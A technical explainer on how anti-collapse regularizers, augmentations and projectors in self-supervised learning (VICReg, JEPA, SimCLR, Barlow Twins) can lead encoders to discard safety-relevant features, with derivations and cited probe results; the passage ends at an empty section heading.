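# What anti-collapse regularizers in self-supervised learning teach models to ignore

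## How encoders learn without labels, and why they can collapse

Self-supervised learning methods train neural networks on unlabelled data. One large branch, joint-embedding learning, gives a network two related inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph, and adjusts the network until its outputs for them match. The trained network then serves as the first stage of another system, for instance an image classifier or a robot's planner.

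A network can meet this training goal by ignoring its input and giving the same output every time, a failure called collapse. An anti-collapse regularizer is any penalty, training rule or contrast that prevents this, whether or not it is a term in the loss, the number that training minimizes. It makes the outputs differ from input to input, but it doesn't determine which properties of the inputs those differences reflect. A network trained on video of a ball rolling over a wooden table might record the grain of the wood but not the ball. If a driving system's network left out a pedestrian or a red light in the same way, it could contribute to an accident.

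### Training on pairs

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) describe a typical set-up in *VICReg*. They take two random crops of a photograph and distort the colours of each to make a positive pair. An encoder, here a standard image network, turns each crop into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the representation. A projector, made of a few extra layers on top of the encoder, turns each representation into a second vector, called the embedding. The loss acts on the embeddings, and its alignment term draws the two together. In VICReg, this term is the mean squared distance between them. After training, they discard the projector and keep the encoder.

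A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting representations instead of matching them. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023) typically hide four blocks of an image from the encoder and train a predictor to predict their representations from the visible remainder. In video, the predictor uses one observation to predict the representation of the next, and it may also receive the action that a robot took in between. A model trained this way is called a world model because it predicts how its representation of the surroundings will change. JEPA's designers consider it an advantage that the model can skip unneeded detail, whereas methods that reconstruct pixels have to account for everything in the picture.

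### The constant solution

Write $f$ for the encoder and projector together, and $x$ and $x'$ for a positive pair. Suppose $f$ gives the same vector $c$ for every input. Then

$$f(x) = f(x') = c$$
$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2 = \|c - c\|^2 = 0.$$

If an encoder outputs the same vector $c$ for every input, the squared distance between any two outputs is zero, so the alignment term is at its minimum. A prediction objective does not prevent this collapse, because a predictor that always outputs $c$ also has zero error.

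Training does drift toward collapse when nothing prevents it. *JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns by predicting both actions and future representations. In one control run without the action loss, the loss for predicting future representations fell by 97.7% in the first 1,000 steps, which looks like rapid success on a training chart, while the number of directions the representations effectively used shrank from 181 to 24 out of 384. The control covers one task and one random seed.

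Complete collapse gives every input the same embedding. Dimensional collapse leaves only a few directions of the embedding in use, and *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (Hua et al., 2021) ties it to strong correlation between coordinates. For example, if an embedding has two coordinates and the second always copies the first, each can vary widely while all the points lie on one line. Checking the variance of each coordinate misses this, as *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) points out. The singular values of the embeddings reveal it because they measure how far the cloud of points extends along each of its perpendicular axes.

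Anti-collapse regularizers fall into several families. Variance and covariance penalties, as in VICReg, keep every embedding coordinate spread out over a batch of inputs and discourage the coordinates from duplicating one another. Distribution-matching methods push the embeddings towards a chosen distribution. SIGReg, for example, pushes them towards a standard Gaussian by testing many random one-dimensional projections. A stop-gradient treats one branch's output as a fixed target, so no gradient passes through it. An EMA target comes from a second encoder whose weights are an exponential moving average of the first's. Contrastive methods push the embeddings of a positive pair away from those of other inputs, called negatives. Clustering methods sort inputs into groups of roughly equal size.

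None of these methods guarantees that every direction stays in use. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained a contrastive model on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, and found that some of its 128 singular values had dropped to zero despite the negatives. They identified one cause in a simplified linear model. When the random distortions used to make pairs vary a feature more than the dataset does, the weights for that feature shrink toward zero.

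### What the loss leaves open

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the JEPA objective in a form that fits most of these methods:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|g(f(x)) - f(x')\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(f(x)).$$

The first term is the alignment term, where $g$ is the predictor. Methods that match embeddings directly omit $g$. $\mathcal{R}$ is the anti-collapse penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. Methods that use stop-gradients and EMA targets may have no explicit $\mathcal{R}$, because the training rule itself serves to prevent collapse.

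The alignment term penalizes features that differ within a pair, while the anti-collapse term requires embeddings to vary across inputs but doesn't specify which features must vary. For example, suppose that two features vary in a set of video clips: a background that stays fixed within each clip but changes from clip to clip, and a light that turns red or green at random in every frame. The embedding has one coordinate, and the regularizer requires only that its variance be one. If the coordinate encodes the background, its next value equals its current value and the alignment loss is zero. If it encodes the light as +1 or −1, the best available prediction of its next value is 0 and the squared error is always 1. Both encoders satisfy the regularizer equally well, but the alignment term favours the one that encodes the background. The background is a slow feature, meaning one that changes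 little within a sequence but differs between sequences.

Real encoders have more coordinates and richer data, and both can change what they keep. Levy and colleagues argue that an encoder can retain the colour of a random light if it helps predict something else in the representation, such as whether a waiting cyclist will ride or stop. Extra coordinates also have to vary, and one may encode the light's colour, or it may encode increasingly fine background detail instead. Capacity alone can determine whether an encoder keeps a variable. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), an encoder with one coordinate for data with two underlying variables kept one variable and discarded the other.

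In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add an auxiliary task to a JEPA, training it to predict a chosen quantity as well as its own next representation. They prove that in deterministic environments, if both losses reach zero, any two observations that differ in that quantity must receive different representations. Unlike an auxiliary task, an anti-collapse regularizer doesn't require anyone to choose a quantity, so it is convenient for unlabelled data but doesn't protect any particular feature.

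### How researchers test what an encoder kept

An encoder retains a feature if the feature's value can be recovered from the representation, and drops it otherwise. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to predict the feature from the representation while the encoder's weights stay frozen. The probe's score should be compared with chance. If a light is red half the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, so a probe with 51% accuracy shows almost nothing about whether the encoder retained the color. For quantities such as position, researchers often report a normalized error, where 1.0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

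Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) defends that restriction because a stronger probe might solve the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, prefer large nonlinear probes because a representation can hold a feature in a form that a world model can use but a linear probe cannot read. Nonlinear probes are better for finding out what an encoder has dropped, because their failure is much stronger evidence that the feature is missing.

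Comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one is just as important. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in a simulation that a network with random weights, about a hundred units wide, already allows an almost perfect linear readout of the two variables behind its inputs. A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that training taught the network anything. Karmann and colleagues found the opposite problem in a version of the video game Pong. Their probe recovered the ball from an untrained encoder with an error of 0.143, but the error rose to 0.999 after the encoder was trained as LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model that relies on SIGReg. Training had removed information that was available at the start, with no sign of trouble in the training loss. A search over training settings brought the error back down to 0.163,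 so at least in this game, the information could be kept without a new regularizer.

Probe scores also depend on the evaluation procedure. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports that a set of encoders scored between 0.9305 and 0.9974 in training logs, but the gap between them shrank to 0.0006 under one protocol on identical frames.

Some studies also estimate mutual information, which measures how much information the representation contains about the feature. For a feature with two equally likely values, the maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, or one bit. The common estimators give a lower bound, so a high estimate is good evidence that the representation retains the feature, but an estimate near zero could also result from a weak estimator.

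Effective rank needs no labels at all. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, compute it from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of a matrix of embeddings. Apart from a tiny constant added for numerical stability, the formula is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four holds 97% of the total and the others hold 1% each, the effective rank falls to about 1.2, although the ordinary rank, which counts nonzero values, is still 4. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) calls this condition soft collapse. Garrido and colleagues studied 110 models and found that, among runs of the same method, those with a higher effective rank generally classified better. They treat high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise against using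 effective rank to compare different methods.

Effective rank is nearly useless for determining whether an encoder has kept a particular feature, because it is calculated only from singular values. If an embedding's direction for the colour of a light is replaced with an equally strong, independent direction for a patch of texture, the singular values and effective rank stay the same, but the embedding no longer encodes the light's colour. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) reports a similar case, in which JEPA-type encoders had effective ranks between 38 and 42, but a probe for a clearly visible two-valued patch scored about 0.51 against a chance level of 0.50. A low effective rank can also mislead. In a simpler environment from the same study, an encoder trained to reconstruct the image retained the feature perfectly with an effective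 rank of 3.3.

Effective rank can be unreliable even as a guide to general quality. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, note that a random mapping can have a high effective rank. They ranked image JEPAs by effective rank and by probe accuracy, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.58 overall, and only 0.29 among models that differed in the size of the hidden blocks.

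### Which features matter for safety

A feature is safety-relevant if a person, planner or monitor needs its value to foresee or prevent harm. This depends on the use, so the colour of a traffic light is safety-relevant for a car but not for software that sorts holiday photographs. The training objective gives some reason to worry about three kinds of safety-relevant feature in particular.

Some hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a parked car pulling out, are exogenous features, meaning that the agent's actions do not influence them. Giving the predictor the action therefore does not help it predict them.

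Small objects occupy few pixels, and rare objects appear in few inputs. Bardes and colleagues compute their penalties over batches of 2,048 images by default. An object that appears in one image out of ten thousand is missing from about four in five such batches. In those batches, a coordinate used only for that object would look constant and trigger the variance penalty. This is a reason to suspect that the penalty discourages encoders from representing rare objects, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

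Signs that an input is unfamiliar are even harder to learn, because the training data contain few examples of them. Singh discovered this by accident. Some small test images looked almost identical to the real environment but were twenty-five times farther from the training data than training frames were from each other. Planning with these images did worse than acting at random. But a probe for the agent's position had an $R^2$ of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, so monitoring only that score would not have revealed the problem.

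### Four tests for the claim

One bad probe score does not establish that an anti-collapse regularizer systematically discards features of these kinds. The claim has to pass four tests.

1. **The feature is visible and encodable.** A camera that points the wrong way loses the pedestrian before any encoder is involved. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of drivers supervising automated cars, counts a hazard as visible if it is directly observable in the forward view when it enters the scene, and the same standard suits a camera. To show that the feature is encodable, it is enough that the same encoder retains it under some other training objective, as Pendharkar's did under reconstruction.

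2. **Encoders drop the feature across random seeds and model sizes.** Singh's results and the collapse in *JEPA Policy* each come from a single seed. Pendharkar used three, and varied the size of the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers; the JEPA's average probe accuracy never rose above 0.56.

3. **The regularizer is the cause.** The training pairs, the prediction loss and limited capacity can all remove a feature on their own. A fair comparison holds those three fixed and changes only the regularizer. Pendharkar's experiment, strong on the first two tests, was not built for this one: the JEPA variants shared the same kinds of anti-collapse mechanism, and the feature came back when one of them also received a reward signal. That result points to what the objective lacked more than to the regularizer.

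4. **The loss affects a decision that bears on harm.** Levy and colleagues observe that a feature absent from the representation cannot inform planning. This holds for a planner that reads nothing else, whereas a car with a separate traffic-light detector may lose nothing. The only direct check is to run the planner or monitor and count its failures. Singh compared three versions of a world model whose prediction errors spanned a sevenfold range, and on distant goals the two most accurate finished farther from the target than a policy of random actions.

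## Training pairs, projectors and the invariances they produce

How the positive pairs are made can remove features regardless of what the anti-collapse regularizer does. Pairs of photographs usually come from augmentation, which randomly distorts one image in two different ways. Typical distortions are cropping, shifting colours, converting to grey, blurring and rotating. The alignment term penalizes any difference between the embeddings of the two versions, so training pushes the encoder towards invariance, meaning that the embedding stays the same when the distortion changes.

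### How a distortion removes a feature

Take one coordinate of the embedding. Let $B$ be the variance of its average value from image to image, and $A$ its average variance among distorted versions of the same image. If $z$ and $z'$ are its values for two independently distorted versions of one image, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = B + A, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,(z - z')^2 = 2A.$$

A variance penalty acts on the total variance, $B + A$, while the alignment term penalizes only $A$. The solution with the lowest loss therefore has $A = 0$ and gets all its variance from differences between images. It satisfies the regularizer completely, and the coordinate doesn't depend on anything the distortions change.

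Negatives lead to the same result. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves that, for any encoder, replacing the embedding of each distorted version of an image with the average over all versions of that image lowers the contrastive loss, unless the versions already shared one embedding. Swapping these embeddings between images then leaves the loss unchanged, as long as no distorted version could have come from two different images. The loss separates the embeddings of different images but doesn't determine which images lie close together, so an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss and still be useless for classification.

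Designers who tune augmentations for object recognition often make the encoder less sensitive to colour on purpose. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the contrastive method SimCLR, explains that two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell many photographs apart. An encoder could therefore match crops by their histograms and learn little about the objects in them. Colour distortion prevents this. Raising its strength from one eighth to full improved SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, whereas a supervised network trained with the same distortions became slightly less accurate.

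### A warning lamp under colour jitter

Suppose that a factory trains an encoder on photographs of machines. Each machine has one lamp, which is red when a safety guard is open and green when it is closed, and half of the photographs show each colour. Colour jitter flips the lamp's apparent colour with probability $p$, independently in each version. Let one coordinate encode the apparent colour as +1 or −1. Two versions disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the squared difference is then 4, so the expected alignment loss is

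$$\mathbb{E}\,(z - z')^2 = 8p(1-p).$$

This comes to 0.72 for $p = 0.1$ and 2 for $p = 0.5$. The coordinate has a variance of 1 in both cases, which satisfies a variance penalty. A coordinate that encodes which of two equally common types of machine is in the picture also has a variance of 1, but it adds nothing to the loss, because jitter doesn't change a machine's shape. If the embedding has room for only one of these coordinates, the encoder will encode the machine's shape rather than the lamp.

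The lamp is easy to see in the camera's images, since nobody jitters them once the system is running. An encoder trained on different pairs could read it without trouble.

The embedding could still encode the hazard in two circumstances. The hazard may have a second cue that the distortion doesn't change. On a traffic light, for example, red is above green, and colour jitter doesn't alter their positions. The embedding may also have unused coordinates, and the lamp, with a penalty of 0.72, may be the lowest-penalty way left to make one of them vary. In that case the anti-collapse regularizer helps to keep the lamp in the embedding, while the training pairs favour removing it.

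### The content and style theorem

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They call the properties that the distortions never change content, $c$, and those that the distortions may change style, $s$. An image is $x = f(c, s)$ and its distorted version is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. The encoder $g$ minimizes

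$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the embeddings, a measure of how widely they spread, and every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum retains all of the content and none of the style. More exactly, its embedding is an invertible function of $c$.

The proof starts from the fact that entropy is highest when the embeddings fill the available cube evenly. Some function of content alone achieves this, and its alignment loss is zero because content never changes within a pair. Every other minimizer must do equally well on both terms, so its output cannot depend on style. If it did, some pairs would get different embeddings and the alignment loss would be above zero. An earlier result about maps onto uniform distributions then shows that the encoder gives different contents different embeddings. Since one encoder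 achieves the best value of both terms, giving the entropy term more weight would not make the encoder represent style.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The function $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so every property is recoverable from the image.
- All properties vary continuously, and their probability density is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style property has some chance of changing within a pair, and the changes cover a whole neighbourhood of its current value.
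- The embedding has exactly as many coordinates as there are content variables.
- Training has unlimited data and finds the global minimum.

A lamp with two colours violates the second assumption. The fourth matters most for regularizers, and von Kügelgen and colleagues tested what happens when it fails. An encoder with fewer coordinates than content variables learned a mixture of those variables. When it had more, it used the extra coordinates to encode some style, because that increases entropy. This matches the lamp example with spare coordinates.

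A probe can also recover style when style is related to content. In simulations with five content and five style variables, a nonlinear probe recovered content almost perfectly. Its $R^2$ for style was only 0.07 when the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content, presumably because the probe could infer much of the style from the content. A monitor could similarly infer a traffic light's color from the position of the lit lamp. This works only while the usual relationship holds, and hazards often involve something out of its usual place.

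The same team then rendered images of seven kinds of object under coloured lights and trained encoders on them with SimCLR's loss, varying the distortions. The table gives the $R^2$ for hue and position and the accuracy for object class when each is predicted from the embedding.

| Distortion used to make the pairs | Object hue | Background hue | Object position | Object class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
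| Colour distortion | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Large crops | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Small crops | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Colour distortion removes most of the information about hue, and cropping removes most of the information about position, as the theorem predicts. The row for small crops is more worrying, because the embedding lost the object's colour completely even though cropping doesn't change it. This is probably because a small crop often misses the object, so the two versions reliably share only the background. An embedding could lose a small hazard in the same way, even if nothing distorts the hazard itself.

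The results for object class do not match the theorem. No distortion changes the class, so it should count as content in every row, but the embedding encodes it reliably only when crops and colour distortion are used together. With small crops alone, accuracy is no better than guessing among seven classes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the encoder relied on shortcuts. Evidently, an encoder can leave out a feature that never changes within a pair if another feature satisfies the loss more easily, an effect called feature suppression.

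They also repeated the experiment with Barlow Twins, which penalizes correlation between coordinates instead of using negatives, and got mostly the same results. Since the pairs stayed fixed while the regularizer changed, these results suggest that the pairs cause the loss of hue. The paper warns that augmentations need to be chosen with particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

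### Invariance in encoders trained on photographs

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, ran the complementary experiment, keeping the regularizer and changing the distortions. They trained three copies of a standard network on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. One copy was trained with only spatial distortions (crops and flips), another with only changes of appearance (colour, greyscale and blur), and the third with the usual combination. They then altered 1,000 test images and measured the cosine similarity between each network's outputs for the original and altered versions, where 1 means no change in direction.

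When the hue was changed, the similarity was 0.42 for the spatial model, 0.99 for the appearance model and 0.93 for the usual combination. An untrained network scored 0.60, so training without colour distortion had made the spatial model more sensitive to hue. For rotation, the similarity was 0.70 for the spatial model and 0.09 for the appearance model, although neither was trained on rotated images. Invariance to one distortion thus extends to related ones, and a designer may remove more information than intended. It also extends to real changes in a scene. In one set of photographs taken under light of different colours, the similarity was 0.78 for the spatial model and 0.99 for the appearance model.

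Even at a similarity of 0.99, a probe may be able to amplify the small remaining difference and recover hue. Performance on other tasks is better evidence than similarity that the invariances matter. The spatial model was better at estimating an object's colour, and the appearance model was better at estimating its pose. The usual combination suits object recognition but did poorly on pose. Ericsson and Gouk got consistently good results by combining the outputs of models with different invariances, which requires running more than one encoder.

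Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how adding rotation to a model's training augmentations affects its ability to distinguish orientations. They trained MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes and used a linear probe to predict which of four orientations an image was in, where chance accuracy is 25%. The probe's accuracy was 61.1% when MoCo was trained without rotation and 43.3% when it was trained with rotation.

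In another run, both versions of an image received the same random rotation, so the alignment term no longer penalized the encoder for recording rotation. Accuracy rose only to 45.5%, which shows that removing the penalty on a feature is not enough to make an encoder keep it. Perhaps other features already distinguished the images, and recording rotation as well would have reduced the loss only a little.

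### Training an encoder to keep what a distortion changes

Requiring the feature explicitly did help. Xiao and colleagues put several small projectors on one shared encoder. One projector learns to be invariant to every distortion, and each of the others is sensitive to a single distortion, such as rotation. For the rotation projector, the positive pair is two versions of an image with the same rotation but different colours, and versions with another rotation are negatives. The projector can separate positives from negatives only if the encoder's output preserves information about rotation.

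Accuracy on rotation rose to 65.2%, higher than when training included no rotated images, while object recognition accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 80.2%. On a dataset of 1,010 species, separate projectors for colour and rotation raised accuracy from 36.2% to 44.0%. The negatives here preserve a particular feature because they were chosen for that purpose.

The idea works for other kinds of data. *Seasonal Contrast* (2021) applies it to satellite images, with one projector that responds to seasonal change and ignores artificial distortions, and another that does the reverse. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies it to music and gives each distortion of interest its own projector. These methods require only that differently distorted versions be distinguishable, whereas strict equivariance also requires the embedding to change predictably with the input, for example by turning through a fixed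 angle whenever the image does.

All of these methods require a designer to name the feature in advance and have an operation that varies it. This is easy for colour and rotation, but no simple pixel operation makes a pedestrian step off the kerb. A designer who could generate such pairs would already know which hazard the representation should preserve.

### Masking instead of distortion

I-JEPA, the image model from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, uses no colour changes or other hand-made distortions. It learns only by predicting the representations of hidden blocks, each covering 15–20% of the image. Encoding a feature therefore raises the prediction loss if the feature can't be predicted from its surroundings, even when no distortion would alter it.

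A model trained with masking should learn the colour of a car's paint, since the visible half of the car shows the colour of the hidden half. It might not learn the colour of the warning lamp, which is small enough to fit inside one masked block. If nothing else in the picture depends on the lamp's colour, the best prediction is an average of red and green. Masking removes the penalty that jitter put on encoding the lamp's colour, but may introduce another.

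Masking preserved more spatial detail in tests with simple rendered shapes. A linear probe for depth scored 72.4% on I-JEPA, against 53.4% for DINO and 62.8% for iBOT, both of which match distorted views. I-JEPA was the largest of the three models, so size could explain part of the gap. However, data2vec, another masking method, reached 71.3% with a network the same size as iBOT's. I-JEPA scored almost the same as DINO and iBOT on counting objects.

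To see what the predictions contain, the team trained a generator to turn the predictor's output back into pictures. The pictures consistently showed parts of objects in the right pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, while fine detail and background varied from sample to sample. The encoder may hold information that the predictor's output lacks.

The shape of the hidden region also matters a great deal. In a comparison that varied only the masks, models learned to predict representations of hidden regions and were then tested on ImageNet classification with few labels. Hiding I-JEPA's usual four blocks gave 54.2% accuracy, compared with 15.5% for hiding three of the image's four quarters and 17.6% for hiding random patches.

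### What the projector absorbs

A feature that is missing from the embedding can survive in the encoder's representation. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, one for a machine's shape and one for the colour of its lamp. If the projector multiplies the colour coordinate by zero, colour jitter cannot change the embedding. No training signal then reaches the encoder's colour coordinate through the projector, so nothing pushes the encoder to remove or keep the colour.

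The 2020 SimCLR paper added rotation, noise and an edge filter to the training distortions, then trained small nonlinear probes on the layers before and after the projector to detect which transformation an image had undergone. Both layers output 2,048 numbers.

| What the probe had to identify | Chance | Before the projector | After the projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
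| Rotation, four angles | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation could be predicted only at chance from the embedding but remained readable in the encoder. Colour stayed readable in the embedding, but the probe only had to detect whether an image had any colour, which is much easier than telling red from green. *Substance or Style* (2023) found the same gap between encoder and embedding in another SimCLR model. It also found that a large nonlinear probe recovered about 11 percentage points more from the embedding than a linear one, so some of the information that seems lost after the projector is still there but harder to read.

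Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, studied why discarding the projector can improve ImageNet classification by up to about 30 percentage points. They attribute the gain mainly to a mismatch between the training goal and the later task. To test this, they kept SimCLR's loss but made each positive pair two different images of the same class. A probe on the projector's output then did better on ImageNet than a probe on the encoder's output. Pictures generated from the two kinds of model also showed that the last projector layers lost a dog's breed when trained with ordinary augmentations, while every layer kept it when trained with same-class pairs.

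Supervised networks behave similarly. Bordes and colleagues trained a supervised network to predict the rotation of rendered objects. A probe read the rotation best from the last layer and the position of the light best from three to five layers earlier. The network had no anti-collapse regularizer, so loss of information near the output is a more general result of training for one goal.

In a SimCLR model trained on the same kind of images, an object's rotation was easiest to read from the encoder's last block, but the hue of the light was easier to read from the block before it. A probe that fails on the final representation therefore doesn't show that the whole encoder lacks the feature, and a monitor with access to earlier layers may still detect it. A planner that reads only the final representation can't recover the feature from those layers.

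### Encoders that stay low-rank behind the projector

The projector also sits between the encoder and the anti-collapse regularizer. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that an embedding can be well spread even when the representation has collapsed. Let the representation be $(X, 0)$, where $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that it varies in only one of two directions. A nonlinear projector can turn it into $(X, |X|)$, whose coordinates both vary and are uncorrelated. The embedding's covariance therefore shows variation in two directions, although the representation varies in only one.

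In LeJEPA, an image method that applies SIGReg after the projector, the encoder's output on 100 ImageNet classes had an effective rank of about 36, or 7% of its 512 dimensions. Adding a second SIGReg penalty directly to the encoder raised the effective rank only to about 46, or 9%. The average cosine similarity between different images fell from 0.58 to 0.01, a sign that the embeddings were more spread out, but accuracy dropped from 60.4% to 58.9% with a linear probe and from 52.4% to 48.1% with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Regularizing the encoder directly therefore doesn't necessarily fix its low rank. A likely reason is that each of SIGReg's random projections mixes all directions, so a few strong directions can compensate for many weak ones.

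This is compatible with the finding that the encoder holds more information than the embedding, because a feature can be present in a direction with so little variance that it adds almost nothing to the effective rank. A probe can scale that direction up and recover the feature, but the feature would have little effect on a method that compares representations by distance, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier.

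Demirel and colleagues propose a penalty that acts on each direction separately. For a representation with $d$ dimensions, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \ln\det(\Sigma + \varepsilon I) - d\,\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Leaving $\varepsilon$ aside, a direction with variance $s$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - \ln s - 1)$. That is 0 when $s = 1$ and about 1.8 when $s = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero. They average the representations over several distorted versions of each image before computing the penalty, so that it mainly rewards differences between images.

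They added this penalty to the encoders of six existing methods, including VICReg, SimCLR and LeJEPA, and changed nothing else. Over three random seeds, effective rank and nearest-neighbour accuracy rose substantially in all six. λ-JEPA, their complete method, applies the penalty to both the encoder and the embedding. After 100 epochs with a small network, it averaged 77.6% on eight other image datasets, against 68.7% for LeJEPA. Where a regularizer acts and what form it takes can therefore change the representation a user gets from an encoder, even with the same pairs. These tests all use image classification, and they don't show whether the extra directions encode details such as the colour of a lamp.

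Averaged over classes, the six encoders also became more sensitive to distortions, and the paper proves that an encoder can have too little of this sensitivity. Take a property with a variance of 1. Let $E$ be the smallest possible squared error when predicting it from one distorted version of an image. Let $\theta$ be the largest ratio, in any direction of the representation, of the variance within images to the variance between them. If $D$ is the squared error of the best linear prediction from the image averages, then

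$$\sqrt{D} \ge \sqrt{E} - \sqrt{\theta}.$$

For the warning lamp with a 10% chance of a flip, $E$ is 0.36 if nothing else in the picture indicates its colour. As the encoder approaches perfect invariance, $\theta$ goes to zero, and at least 36% of the variance in the lamp's true colour remains unexplained, however well the representation is spread out.

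## Variance and covariance penalties

Variance and covariance penalties depend only on simple statistics of a batch of embeddings. On video, an encoder can satisfy both by recording a fixed background and ignoring everything that moves.

### The VICReg loss

VICReg computes its loss from two batches of embeddings, $Z$ and $Z'$, which come from two distorted versions of the same $n$ images. Each embedding has $d$ coordinates. With the weights that Bardes and colleagues chose, the loss is

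$$\mathcal{L} = 25\,\big[s(Z, Z') + v(Z) + v(Z')\big] + c(Z) + c(Z').$$

The alignment term is the mean squared distance between the two embeddings of each image:

$$s(Z, Z') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|z_i - z'_i\|^2.$$

The variance term rules out the constant embedding that would make $s$ zero. Let $z^j$ be the values of coordinate $j$ across the batch, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small constant, 0.0001 in their experiments. Then

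$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j) + \varepsilon}\Big).$$

A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with a standard deviation of 1 or more adds nothing. The formula uses the standard deviation instead of the variance because the gradient of the variance shrinks to zero as a coordinate approaches a constant, so a penalty on the variance would be too weak to stop the collapse. The variance term treats each coordinate separately, so $d$ copies of one feature can satisfy it.

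The covariance term penalizes such copies. If $C(Z)$ is the covariance matrix of the batch,

$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} [C(Z)]_{ij}^2.$$

*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) notes that zero covariance between two variables rules out only linear dependence. Suppose $x$ is an object's position, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coordinates $\sqrt{2}\cos(\pi x)$, $\sqrt{2}\cos(2\pi x)$, $\sqrt{2}\cos(3\pi x)$ and so on all have a variance of 1 and no covariance with each other. Any number of coordinates can therefore be functions of a single number without incurring a penalty. Bardes and colleagues use a wide nonlinear projector partly to counter this, because decorrelating its outputs can also reduce nonlinear dependence in the representation.

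In the VICReg paper's ImageNet tests, training collapsed without either penalty. A linear probe reached 57.5% accuracy with the variance penalty alone and 68.6% with both. But shuffling the embeddings among the images in a batch would leave both penalties unchanged, so only the alignment term connects an embedding to what its image shows.

### The Barlow Twins loss

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, combine similar requirements in one matrix. They embed two distorted versions, $A$ and $B$, of every image in a batch and subtract each coordinate's mean. They then compute the correlation between coordinate $i$ in version $A$ and coordinate $j$ in version $B$:

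$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}\, z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}}.$$

The loss pushes this matrix towards the identity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

The diagonal entries measure how well a coordinate agrees across the two versions, and the off-diagonal entries measure whether one coordinate duplicates another. The loss has no separate variance penalty because the division makes it independent of a coordinate's scale and a constant coordinate cannot reach a correlation of 1.

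When Zbontar and colleagues removed parts of the loss, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.3% with only the diagonal term and to 0.1% with only the off-diagonal term. With 1,000 classes, 0.1% is chance, so decorrelation alone taught the encoder nothing useful for classification.

*Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) points out that this loss decorrelates coordinates only in pairs. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1. The coordinates $a$, $b$ and $ab$ are pairwise uncorrelated, but $ab$ adds no information beyond $a$ and $b$.

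### What a feature costs in a sequence

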